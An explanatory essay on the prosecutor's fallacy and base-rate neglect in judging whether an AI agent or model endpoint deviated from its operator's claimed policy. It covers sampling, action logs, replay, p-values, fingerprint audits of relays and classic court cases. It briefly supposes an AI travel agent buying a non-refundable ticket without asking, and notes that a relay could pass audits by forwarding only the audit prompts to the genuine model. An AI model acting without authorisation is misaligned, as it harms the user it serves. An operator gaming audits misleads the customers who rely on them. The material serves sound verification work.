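# The prosecutor's fallacy and base-rate neglect in judging whether an AI agent deviated from its claimed policy

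## Claimed policies, action records and the question put to an adjudicator

The prosecutor's fallacy is mistaking the probability of the evidence, if the accused is innocent, for the probability that the accused is innocent, given the evidence. Base-rate neglect is judging a case on its particular evidence while ignoring how common guilt is among comparable cases. Both errors can arise in disputes over AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as search engines, calendars or payment services so that they can act as well as write. Suppose an agent's operator, the company or person who runs it, says that it runs on a particular model with particular settings. A customer reads the agent's log, finds several actions that this model would rarely take, and concludes that the operator is running something else.

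The customer may be right, but an honestly run language-model agent will also sometimes do rare things, because it chooses its actions partly at random. How heavily a rare record should count against the operator depends on quantities that are not in the log.

### How an agent picks an action

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a paper on checking the output of model providers, describe the process in two stages. The model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling algorithm then picks one token with the help of pseudo-random numbers. Most modern serving software does this by adding random noise to each logit and taking the token with the highest total:

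$$t = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T\,g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $g_i$ is noise from a fixed Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is the temperature setting. Gumbel noise makes the chance of picking token $i$ proportional to $e^{\ell_i/T}$. At temperature zero, the noise has no effect and the sampler always picks the top-scoring token. Higher temperatures make lower-scoring tokens more likely.

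A tool call is a string of tokens (the tool's name and its arguments), so the randomness in a model's words also applies to its actions. In a given situation $s$ (everything in the model's input at that moment), each possible action $a$ has a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The function $\pi$ is the agent's policy. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate it directly by offering a model several tools that do the same job, repeating the request many times and counting how often the model picks each tool.

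Such counts are usually lopsided. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a choice among five interchangeable services in each of ten categories, such as weather forecasting and translation, and rotated the list so that every service came first equally often. For each model, they measured the share of probability that would have to be moved to make its choices even. For preferences among the services, the averages ran from 0.25 to 0.37. An agent's tool choices can help identify the model behind it only if models differ in their preferences. They sometimes did, but several models from different companies shared many favourites, which limits the inference.

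### What the operator claims and what the log keeps

The claimed policy is the operator's stated rule for the probability of each action in each situation. The operator states it indirectly, by naming a model and a configuration that determine these probabilities. For a served model, Karvonen and colleagues include in the specification the weights, the numerical precision, the temperature, the filters that discard unlikely tokens, and the seed, the number that fixes the whole sequence of pseudo-random draws.

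An agent's policy also depends on its system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's request) and on its tool list. Blankenstein and colleagues found that small changes to a tool's description could substantially shift which tools models choose, and that models favour tools near the top of the list. The statement "It runs model M" therefore does not fully specify a policy. Two honest operators of M with different system prompts run different policies, and an accuser who computes probabilities from M with no system prompt may be testing a claim that neither operator made. Wang and colleagues report that this error occurs in audits based on a model's text, where the provider's own system prompt changes the wording and an honest provider is wrongly flagged for substituting the model.

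Deviation means that something other than the claimed policy produced the recorded actions, such as a substituted model or undisclosed instructions. It does not require bad intent. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being sampled, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. Under this definition, the bug caused an unintended deviation. It affected an endpoint, the address at which an operator serves a model to customers. Much of the evidence on deviation concerns endpoints rather than whole agents.

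The action record is the log of what the agent did and in which situations. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an audit needs from this log to reach a defensible verdict. The log must show the actions and their context, contain enough detail to decide whether the agent broke a rule, identify who was responsible, and resist tampering. A log that mentions every action can still lack the necessary detail. For example, if it records a database call but omits the query and the returned data, an auditor knows that the call took place but cannot reconstruct it. If applying a rule depends on a missing field, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". The paper grades protection against tampering from none, through append-only logs and logs with cryptographically chained entries, up to digitally signed logs.

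Nian and colleagues have compliance with rules in mind. An adjudicator who has to compare the record with a claimed policy needs, for each decision:

- the full input to the model, including the system prompt and the earlier steps of the session
- the tools on offer, with their descriptions and their order
- the action, with its arguments
- the model and sampling settings that the operator claimed at the time
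- failed calls, retries and blocked attempts

Retries are easy to overlook. If a log keeps only successful calls, a tool that fails less often than its rivals will look over-used even when the agent has followed its claimed policy.

Even a complete and authentic record of this kind contains only the outcomes of the draws. If the agent picked tool D once, that entry is consistent with a policy that always picks D, one that picks it half the time and one that picks it once in a hundred. Unless the operator records the distribution, it can be estimated only from many comparable decisions. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that logs the available actions at each step and the probability of each, next to the action it took. The verifier has to trust those logged probabilities, which may be reasonable for the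 paper's purpose of tracing a log to its owner. In a dispute about deviation, however, the accused party supplies the probabilities, and an operator who had swapped the model could log the claimed model's probabilities beside the substitute's actions.

### Why one mismatch does not settle the matter

Ordinary software allows a much simpler test. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks of computers whose owners do not trust one another. Each machine keeps a tamper-evident log of its inputs and outputs. A second machine, the witness, fetches that log, starts a reference copy of the software from a saved state, feeds it the logged inputs and compares the results with the logged outputs. The software must be deterministic, meaning that the same state and inputs always give the same outputs. A single discrepancy then shows that the machine is faulty,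 without anyone having to estimate a probability, and the witness never reports a correct machine as faulty.

Replaying an agent that samples its actions gives no such guarantee. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models through 19 tasks, such as searching email and booking meetings, ten times each at temperature 1.0. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Over ten runs of the same task, the models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences of tools, depending on the model, and the arguments they passed to the tools varied more than the sequences did. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and there were few tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer agents. Still, someone who replayed one of these runs and took any mismatch as proof of deviation would routinely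 have been wrong about agents that had followed their claimed policy.

Setting the temperature to zero does not fully prevent this. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different outputs. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, and on a busy server that order depends on how many requests it is processing together. According to a Thinking Machines Lab analysis quoted in Willison (2025), this varying load is the main reason nearly all endpoints are nondeterministic. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and the text then continues from a different word.

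Engineers can restore replay, though deterministic serving is slower. Karvonen and colleagues find that over 98% of tokens match exactly if the verifier has the seed and a trusted copy of the model. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that all 10,000 runs matched when the seed, software and type of processor were fixed, but a different generation of processor still produced tiny deviations in the logits. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from deterministic serving. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), some software skips the random draw when only one candidate token survives the filters. If the verifier's software draws anyway, its later random draws no longer match the original ones.

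An adjudicator who has the seeds and a matching setup should replay the run, because replay is far better evidence than an argument from improbability. The statistical problem arises when these are missing and the adjudicator has only the log.

### Misconduct and deviation

A complaint about an agent can mix accusations of misconduct and deviation, which need different evidence. Misconduct means the agent did something harmful or unauthorised, while deviation means its actions did not come from the claimed policy.

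Suppose an AI travel agent buys a non-refundable ticket without asking, and the claimed model does this once in several hundred requests. The customer has a real grievance and perhaps a claim for compensation, but the operator told the truth about what it was running. If an operator instead quietly replaces the advertised model with a cheaper one that handles every booking correctly, its claim is false even though no customer's trip suffers.

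An adjudicator establishes misconduct by comparing the log with a rule, such as one requiring the user's approval before a certain tool is used, and one entry can be enough. (Nian and colleagues call such rules "policies", but not in the sense of a distribution over actions.) Haeberlen and colleagues make a related distinction for their networks, where a machine can act against a protocol's intent without violating its specification, in which case the witness will find no fault. One entry hardly ever establishes deviation, because the claimed policy still allows the actions it makes rare. The gravity of an action does not show deviation by itself either, because a disastrous action is evidence of a substituted model only to the extent that such a model would have been more likely than the claimed one to take it.

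### Bayes' theorem in odds form

That last comparison has an exact form. The conditional probability of $A$ given $B$, written $P(A \mid B)$, is the probability of $A$ among only those cases in which $B$ holds:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$.

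Let $H$ stand for "the agent deviated", $\bar{H}$ for "it did not", and $E$ for the action record. The prior probability $P(H)$ is the probability of deviation before anyone takes the record into account, and the posterior probability $P(H \mid E)$ is the probability afterwards. Applying the definition above twice gives $P(H \mid E) = P(E \mid H)\,P(H)/P(E)$, and the same holds with $\bar{H}$ in place of $H$. Dividing one equation by the other removes $P(E)$ and leaves Bayes' theorem in odds form:

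$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\bar{H} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \bar{H})} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\bar{H})}$$

The posterior odds of deviation equal the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is the probability of the record if the agent deviated, divided by its probability if it did not. Statisticians also call it a likelihood ratio when both hypotheses are specific enough to give an exact probability for the record. A factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a factor below 1 lowers them.

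Suppose a neighbour is home one evening in five, so the prior odds that she is home are 1 to 4. Her kitchen light is on 90% of the time when she is home, and a timer turns it on 30% of the time when she is away. If the light is on tonight, the Bayes factor is 0.90/0.30 = 3, the posterior odds are 3 to 4, and the probability that she is home is 3/7, or about 43%. The light triples the odds that she is home, but she is still more likely to be away. Counting evenings gives the same answer. Out of 100 evenings, she is home with the light on for 18 and away with the light on for 24, and 18 out of 42 is about 43%.

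### The running example

An agent needs weather data and can get it from four equivalent tools, A, B, C and D. Under the claimed policy, it picks them with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, independently each time. This policy lies 0.45 from an even split by the measure Blankenstein and colleagues use. That is more lopsided than their averages but plausible, because in some categories every model whose choices they plotted heavily favored a single service.

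The log contains 20 such decisions, and in three of them the agent picked D.

A real case would be harder to judge than this example, which assumes that the record is authentic and complete and that the four probabilities are known exactly. In practice someone has to estimate the probabilities, and this is hard for rare options. Wang and colleagues take 50 samples per situation in their main tests, but an option with probability 0.01 fails to appear in 50 draws about 60% of the time. The example also assumes that the agent's calls are independent, though an agent that has its earlier calls in its input may be more likely to repeat them.

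Under the claimed policy, an agent making 20 decisions would pick D 0.2 times on average, and would pick it three or more times in only about one in a thousand such records. The adjudicator, however, has to judge how probable it is that the agent deviated given this record, which is $P(H \mid E)$. The claimed policy gives only $P(E \mid \bar{H})$. Bayes' theorem also requires $P(E \mid H)$, which depends on what might have been running instead of the claimed policy, and the prior odds, which depend on how often comparable operators deviate.

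## Three meanings of "improbable under the claimed policy"

The one-in-a-thousand figure is not the only probability that an accuser could compute from the log in the running example. The words "improbable under the claimed policy" can refer to any of these:

- the probability of the exact sequence of actions in the log
- the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, on a measure that someone chose before reading the log
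- the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, on a pattern that someone noticed while reading the log

They all use the same four tool probabilities, but for a single log they can range from one in a thousand to one in a trillion.

### The exact sequence of actions

Because the example's decisions are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

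$$P(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \pi(a_1) \times \pi(a_2) \times \dots \times \pi(a_n)$$

Each factor is below one, so the product shrinks with every decision. In 20 decisions, an honest agent will on average pick A 14 times, B four times, C about twice and D hardly ever. A log with 14 picks of A, four of B and two of C is therefore not suspicious, yet the probability of those picks in a given order is $0.70^{14} \times 0.20^4 \times 0.09^2$, or about 1 in 11 million.

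The policy's entropy gives the typical figure for a log of any length. The surprisal of an action is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which comes to 0.36 for A and 4.6 for D. Entropy is the average surprisal when the agent follows the policy:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a) = 0.834 \text{ nats per decision}$$

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A typical log of $n$ decisions has a probability of about $e^{-nH}$. This is about 1 in 18 million for 20 decisions and about $10^{-72}$ for 200, give or take several powers of ten. An honest agent produces a log about this improbable nearly every time it makes 200 decisions, because some sequence has to occur and the probability is spread over a huge number of possible sequences, more than a trillion even for 20 decisions.

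No fixed threshold can make the sequence probability a valid test. The most likely sequence of 20 decisions is A every time, and its probability is $0.70^{20}$, or about 0.0008. An adjudicator who treated any sequence rarer than one in a thousand as proof of deviation would therefore have to conclude that every agent that made 20 decisions had deviated, whatever it did.

Suppose the disputed log has 12 picks of A, three of B and two of C, besides the three of D. Its exact sequence has a probability of about 1 in 1.1 trillion. An ordinary honest log of 33 decisions is about as improbable, though an accuser could make the figure sound damning.

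The sequence's probability under the claimed policy is informative only when compared with another number. Comparing it with the probability of the same sequence under a rival policy leads to the Bayes factor. Alternatively, the sequence's surprisal can be compared with the surprisal that the claimed policy usually produces over the same number of decisions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this second comparison to audit the text that endpoints return. It adds up the surprisal of a reply's tokens, subtracts the total expected under the claimed model, and divides by the standard deviation. By the same arithmetic, the disputed log has a surprisal of 27.7 nats against an expected 16.7, which is 3.1 standard deviations above the expected value. A log containing only A is 2.7 standard deviations below it, although that is the most likely sequence. To judge how unusual such a score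 is, one needs the tail probability, which is the probability of a score at least that extreme.

### A measure fixed in advance

Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, illustrate the difference with 41 tosses of a fair coin. A jumbled sequence of heads and tails has the same probability as 40 heads followed by one tail, $2^{-41}$, but only the second suggests cheating. They also describe the real case of Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey who conducted drawings for the top line on the ballot. Democrats won 40 of the 41 drawings. If the drawings were fair, the exact sequence of winners had a probability of about 1 in 2.2 trillion, as did every other sequence. Only 42 of the possible sequences contain 40 or more Democratic wins, so the probability of a result that lopsided was about 1 in 50 billion. The probability of 21 or more Democratic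 wins was one half. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court suggested changes to the drawings but did not order them, and Caputo was not punished.

A tail probability, or p-value, adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one on some measure. In the running example, let the measure be the number of times the agent picks D, and suppose that the accuser settled on it before opening the log. Under the claimed policy, this number $X$ follows a binomial distribution with 20 trials and probability 0.01:

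$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{20-k}$$

$$= 1 - 0.8179 - 0.1652 - 0.0159 = 0.0010$$

Exactly three picks of D account for 0.00096 of this probability, and four or more account for the small remainder. Including the more extreme results makes little difference here, but it matters in long logs, where every exact count is fairly improbable. In 2,000 decisions, the expected number of D picks is 20, but the probability of exactly 20 is only about 9%. The probability of 20 or more is above one half, which shows that 20 picks is an ordinary result.

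The figure 0.0010 is the share of honest 20-decision logs that would contain three or more picks of D. It is calculated by assuming the agent followed the claimed policy, so it cannot be the probability that the agent did so. The calculation also uses no other policy, so the result is 0.0010 whether the suspected substitute picks D half the time or never. If the substitute never picks D, however, the picks of D in the log show that the operator did not use it throughout.

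The calculation also assumes more than the operator's honesty. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, and that a small one does not show which assumption is wrong. If the claimed model picks D with probability 0.03 instead of 0.01, an honest agent will pick it three or more times in 2.1% of logs, about twenty times as often as at 0.01. Repetition has an even larger effect. If an agent that picks D once also picks it for the next two decisions, a single rare draw among the first 18 decisions is enough to produce three picks, and the probability of that is about 17%.

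### A pattern noticed afterwards

Suppose the three picks of D came at decisions 4, 11 and 17. The probability of D at all three of these positions is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. An accuser who cited this figure would be choosing the positions after reading the log, and would have named whichever three turned up out of the 1,140 ways to choose three positions from 20. The probability that D appears at some three positions is the 0.0010 already calculated, which is about a thousand times higher.

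The choice of measure can have the same effect, and it is harder to spot. Imagine that the log also covers 49 other kinds of task, each with 20 decisions and its own tool that the claimed policy picks 1% of the time. An accuser who reads the whole log will notice any of the 50 rare tools that appears three or more times. The probability that an honest log contains at least one such tool is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0010)^{50} \approx 0.049$$

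so about one honest log in twenty offers a "one in a thousand" pattern. Choosing the stretch of log works the same way. A log of 2,000 weather decisions divides into 100 blocks of 20, and the probability that at least one block contains three or more picks of D is nearly 10%. It is higher still if the accuser may start the block anywhere.

If an accuser would have reported any of $k$ patterns, each with tail probability $p$, the probability that at least one appears is at most $kp$, even if the patterns overlap. Multiplying the p-value by $k$, known as the Bonferroni correction, therefore gives an upper bound on that probability. But someone who reads a log and notices something odd has no list of the other things that would have seemed odd, so nobody knows $k$. Choosing a pattern this way violates what Greenland and colleagues count as a hidden assumption of p-values, that analysts did not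 use interim results to decide which analyses to present.

A pattern found afterwards can still be evidence. According to *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, some authors after the Second World War used the name "Cournot's principle" for the rule that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Gurevich and Passmore relax this rule to require only that the description of the event be independent of the outcome. They accept a description written afterwards if it is so simple that someone could naturally have written it beforehand. For example, someone could have thought of counting the wins of Caputo's own party before seeing his results. "The agent picked its rarest tool three times" is also a description of this kind, while "it picked D at decisions 4, 11 and 17" is not. Requiring a simple description keeps $k$ small but does not reduce it to one.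 There are still many simple descriptions, and Gurevich and Passmore themselves warn that if people specify enough rare events, one of them is likely to happen.

Fresh data avoids this problem. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that people who evaluate agents from their logs read transcripts first, narrow a general question to specific conditions, and then validate the resulting rubric on held-back logs. Similarly, an accuser who has noticed D in one stretch of the record can write down the measure and the threshold, then count D in decisions that nobody on the accusing side has read. If D again appears three or more times in 20 decisions, the figure 0.0010 applies to the new stretch as calculated.

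### A current audit that ends in a p-value

Auditors of endpoints can fix everything beforehand because they send the requests themselves. Miao, Huang and colleagues do this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* with their distributional fingerprint audit (DFA) of October 2026. The audit is meant for relays, which resell access to other companies' models, and it tests their replies to simple questions, not the behaviour of whole agents.

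The audit uses five prompts, two in Chinese and three in English. Each asks the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have marked preferences even when asked to choose at random, and these differ from model to model. A program written in advance assigns every reply to a category, with one category for replies that break the format. The auditor first collects 1,000 replies to each prompt from a trusted reference endpoint, usually the developer's own, and stores the counts. Auditing a relay then takes 50 replies to each prompt, or 250 requests, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 US cents for the four models that Miao and colleagues priced.

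For each prompt, the auditor compares the relay's counts with the reference counts by means of Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed count} - \text{expected count})^2}{\text{expected count}}$$

The sum runs over all categories at both endpoints, and the expected counts are calculated as if both endpoints had the same proportions. A standard approximation converts the statistic into a p-value for that prompt, but it needs reasonably large expected counts. It would be unreliable for an option like tool D, which an honest endpoint would produce only 0.5 times on average in 50 replies.

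The five p-values then have to become one. Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test, which Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, proposed for p-values that may depend on one another. It transforms each p-value, averages the results and transforms the average back:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

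A p-value of 0.5 contributes zero to the sum, while a very small one contributes a large amount. DFA replaces any p-value below 0.0001 with 0.0001. If one prompt reaches that floor and the other four give 0.5, then $T$ is about 637 and the combined p-value is 0.0005. A single revealing prompt can therefore make the combined p-value small, which is useful when a relay imitates the claimed model on the others. The combined p-value here is five times the smallest p-value, as under the Bonferroni correction. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) proves that the two methods become equivalent at very small significance levels for a broad class of p-values.

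Agreement among the prompts, however, adds little. Five p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.05, whereas Fisher's method, which assumes independence, would give about 0.0009. In return, the method gives some protection against dependence. The transformed p-values follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes that the average of such variables has the same distribution whether they are independent or always equal. Between these two extremes, the method is approximate. *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test* (Ota, 2026) shows that it can be inexact at ordinary cut-offs such as 0.05 when many correlated p-values are combined. That result applies as the number of p-values grows without limit, so it does not show how large the error is with five.

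In trials with 16 models, the method separated honest serving from full substitution well. Miao and colleagues ran 1,000 audits for each pairing of a claimed model with the model that actually replied. The average combined p-value was between about 0.5 and 0.6 when the two were the same, and mostly between 0.001 and 0.0001 when they differed. The highest average among the 240 substitutions was about 0.005. For four claimed models, they also report that over 99.5% of decisions were correct at a cut-off of 0.05. That accuracy is an average in which honest audits have only one sixteenth of the weight, so by itself it is consistent with wrongly rejecting up to 8% of them. The combined p-value can never fall below 0.0001 because of the floor, however different the endpoints are.

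### What the audit's null hypothesis covers

The null hypothesis is the statement that a test assumes when it calculates a p-value. For DFA it is

$$P_{\text{relay}}(\cdot \mid x, c) = P_{\text{reference}}(\cdot \mid x, c) \quad \text{for every audit request } (x, c)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $c$ is the configuration that the auditor asked for. It concerns the distribution of replies to five prompts, and the identity of the model appears nowhere in it. A relay that recognises the audit prompts and forwards only those to the genuine model satisfies this hypothesis while cheating its customers on everything else. A relay that runs the genuine model behind an added system prompt may violate it. Miao and colleagues state that the test alone cannot tell whether a discrepancy comes from a substituted model, added retrieval or tools, or some other change in the way the relay serves the model.

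The running example shows how a setting can be responsible. Suppose that each tool's name is a single token and that the claimed probabilities hold at temperature 1. If the operator raises the temperature to 1.5, the same model picks A, B, C and D with probabilities of about 0.57, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.03. It picks D three or more times in about 2.8% of logs instead of 0.1%. If the operator instead applies a filter that keeps only the most likely options until their probabilities add up to at least 80%, only A and B remain and the agent never picks D.

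Miao and colleagues measured the effect on four models. They left the model in place, changed the relay's configuration in up to 26 ways, and ran 100 audits for each combination:

- With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of its audits under every configuration, but some configurations led to frequent rejections of the other three models.
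- With moderate changes, such as a request for answers in JSON (a structured data format), DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1%.
- With large changes, such as an added persona or an instruction to prefer the last option, GPT-6 Sol never passed. Claude and DeepSeek failed every audit under most of these configurations and passed every audit under a few.

Such a rejection is correct if the operator promised a particular configuration and served another, but mistaken if the operator promised only a named model and chose a sensible configuration for it. To allow for this, Mei and colleagues use a composite null hypothesis, under which an endpoint counts as honest if any configuration from a list of legitimate ones could have produced its replies. This wider hypothesis makes cheating harder to detect. When the researchers calibrated two older audits to it, neither could detect an endpoint that sent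 10% of its requests to another model, at least with short replies and 200 requests.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) instead narrows the accusation to one alternative hypothesis, that the endpoint sends some fraction of requests to a different, cheaper model. It excludes changes in temperature or reasoning effort because they bring the seller no extra profit when customers pay by the token. This makes it clearer what the auditor is looking for, but a change in temperature can still alter the replies the auditor uses to reach a verdict.

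The same ambiguity remains when the audit examines an agent's tool choices. Wang and colleagues measure the distance between two endpoints' tool choices, then shuffle the endpoint labels 1,000 times to see how large a distance chance alone would produce. This avoids the chi-squared formula, which handles rare options poorly. A rejection still establishes only that the tool choices differ. Wang and colleagues warn that it is "not proof of model substitution or provider misconduct", because the serving configuration can also affect tool choices.

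## The prosecutor's fallacy

An accuser can count the picks of tool D correctly, on a measure fixed in advance, and still commit the prosecutor's fallacy by reasoning, "A record like this has a 0.1% chance under the claimed policy, so it is 99.9% certain that the agent deviated." The 0.1% figure is correct in the running example, but the 99.9% certainty does not follow from it.

Let $E$ stand for a log with three or more picks of D in 20 decisions. The accuser knows that $P(E \mid \bar{H}) = 0.0010$, wrongly swaps the two events to assert that $P(\bar{H} \mid E) = 0.0010$, and subtracts this from one to get $P(H \mid E) = 0.999$. The subtraction is valid because the agent either deviated or did not. The swap is also called the fallacy of the transposed conditional, and *Lies Damned Lies and Expert Witnesses* (1996) uses this name too.

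### When the two probabilities are equal

For the hypothesis that the agent is honest, Bayes' theorem reads

$$P(\bar{H} \mid E) = P(E \mid \bar{H}) \times \frac{P(\bar{H})}{P(E)}$$

The two conditional probabilities are equal only if the fraction is 1, that is, if the share of honest agents equals the share of all logs that contain three or more picks of D. If 99% of agents are honest, the accuser's swap is correct only if 99% of logs contain three or more picks of D. Honest agents produce such a log one time in a thousand, so even if every deviating agent produced one, the share would be only about 1.1%.

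The same holds for any population in which honesty is the norm. Write $h$ for the share of honest agents, $p$ for the 0.0010, and $q$ for the probability that a deviating agent produces such a log. Then $P(E) = ph + q(1-h)$, and setting this equal to $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{q}{1 - p + q}$$

Since $q$ is at most 1, $h$ is at most $1/(2-p)$, which is just over one half. If more than that share of agents is honest, the swap overstates the probability of deviation, whatever policy the deviating agents run.

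Counting logs shows how large the error can be. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 100,000 agents each produce one log of 20 decisions, and that 1,000 of them deviate by running a substitute that picks D 5% of the time. About 99 of the 99,000 honest agents will pick D three or more times, as will about 75 of the 1,000 deviating ones. An adjudicator who has one of these 174 logs, and knows nothing else about the agent, should put the probability of deviation at 43%. The log is strong evidence because it raises that probability from 1%, but the agent is still more likely to be honest.

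### The experiments behind the name

Thompson and Schumann named the fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987). One of them had talked to an experienced deputy district attorney, who insisted that subtracting the frequency of a matching trait from one gives the probability of guilt. By his rule, a match on a blood type found in 10% of people makes the defendant 90% likely to be guilty. Thompson and Schumann replied that if every lawyer owns a briefcase, and so does one person in ten in the general population, the same rule makes any man with a briefcase 90% likely to be a lawyer. Yet briefcase owners who are not lawyers probably outnumber the lawyers.

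To find out whether other people reason this way, they had 144 undergraduates read about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. The police had caught a suspect nearby and found the mask in a trash can. After giving a first estimate of his guilt, the students read that his hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the mask. Half of them read that an innocent man would have only a 2% chance of matching, and the other half read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Both groups had the same information, but 16 of the 72 students in the first group put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, compared with 3 of the 72 in the second.

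Thompson and Schumann counted every answer of 98% as the fallacy. This criterion is imperfect because a student who started with a 50% probability of guilt and applied Bayes' theorem correctly would also arrive at 98%. In the debriefing, however, students who gave that answer commonly said either that it followed directly from the 2% or that there was only a 2% chance that someone else had committed the crime.

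In the second experiment, 73 undergraduates read about a murder case. A detective thought there was a 10% chance that the victim's neighbour was the killer, then learned that the neighbour had the killer's blood type, which one person in 100 has. The students read one argument that the neighbour was therefore 99% likely to be guilty, and another that the match had very little relevance because about 2,000 people in the city had the same blood type. Twenty-one students accepted the first argument, 50 accepted the second, and only 16 recognised that both were wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the detective should have raised his estimate to 92%. When the students were asked what his new estimate should be, their average answer was 28%. Three answered 99% at least once, and 48 left the estimate at 10% at least once.

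Some students committed the prosecutor's fallacy, but far from all, and the more common error was giving the match too little weight. The students judged alone and stated percentages. Thompson and Schumann caution that a jury's deliberations might correct such errors or reinforce them. *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence Jurors Inferences* did not find mock jurors susceptible to the fallacy in two jury simulations, but it used the term to mean confusing the burden of proof with the probabilistic evidence.

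Thompson and Schumann also point out that the fallacy does little harm when the matching trait is very rare, for instance below 1%. Their calculation assumes that a guilty person is certain to match. This is true of someone who left blood at the scene, but a substituted model may well produce an unremarkable log, so the accuser's figure of 0.1% is not enough to make the fallacy harmless. If the prior probability of deviation is 20% and a deviating agent always picks D three or more times, the posterior is 99.6%, close to the accuser's 99.9%. With the substitute that picks D 5% of the time, it is 95%. With a prior of 1%, the two posteriors are 91% and 43%.

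### The defence attorney's fallacy

Most students in the second experiment were persuaded by an argument that Thompson and Schumann first heard from a criminal defence attorney. The defence attorney's fallacy is to dismiss a match as irrelevant because many other people would match too. The figure of 2,000 people is correct, but nearly all of them have no other connection with the case, while the detective already had a reason to suspect this man. If he had been no more suspect beforehand than anyone else among the city's 200,000 people, the probability of his guilt would be one in 2,000, but even then the match would have made his guilt 100 times more probable.

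An operator could argue the same way: "Agents produce a million logs of this length every day. About a thousand honest ones contain three or more picks of D, so all you have shown is that ours is one of a thousand." The operator has left out the deviating agents. If 1% of the million logs come from agents running the 5% substitute, about 750 of those also contain three or more picks of D. The adjudicator needs both counts. The accuser who cites 99.9% ignores how many honest agents there are, and the operator ignores how much more often deviating agents produce such a log.

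### Collins, Deen and Clark

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She and a neighbour saw a young blonde woman run away, and the neighbour saw her get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted the description, but neither witness could identify them with confidence. So the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor and had him assume a frequency for each of six features, such as 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car and 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache. Multiplying the six frequencies gave 1 in 12 million.

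In *People v. Collins* (1968), a majority of the Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the frequencies and had multiplied them as if they were independent, although most men with beards may well have moustaches too. Even with both errors corrected, he would have committed the fallacy, because he treated the frequency of such couples as the probability that this couple was innocent.

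The court showed this by accepting his number for the sake of argument. Suppose that 12 million couples could have been at the scene, each with a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting the description. Given that at least one couple fits, the probability that another does too is

$$\frac{e-2}{e-1} \approx 0.42$$

This is the chance that another couple in the area also fit the description, not the chance that the Collinses were innocent. The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the chance of innocence. If all 12 million couples were equally suspect beforehand, the prior odds against any one of them being guilty were about 12 million to 1. A match that is 12 million times more probable for the guilty couple than for an innocent one brings those odds to even. By the prosecutor's own number, the match alone made the Collinses about 50% likely to be guilty.

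Andrew Deen received a 16-year sentence in 1991 for three rapes. According to The Independent, the case against him rested solely on a DNA match with semen found on one victim. The court heard that the chance of someone else matching was one in three million, but defence experts later argued that it was closer to one in 700,000. In *Regina v Deen*, decided in December 1993, the Court of Appeal held that the way the statistics were presented was wrong in principle because it contained the prosecutor's fallacy.

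A better estimate of the frequency would not have corrected that error. In a population of 20 million men, about seven would match by chance at a frequency of one in three million, and about 29 at one in 700,000. Both figures measure how rare the profile is. The probability that someone else left the semen also depends on how many other men could have left it and on what else connects the defendant with the crime.

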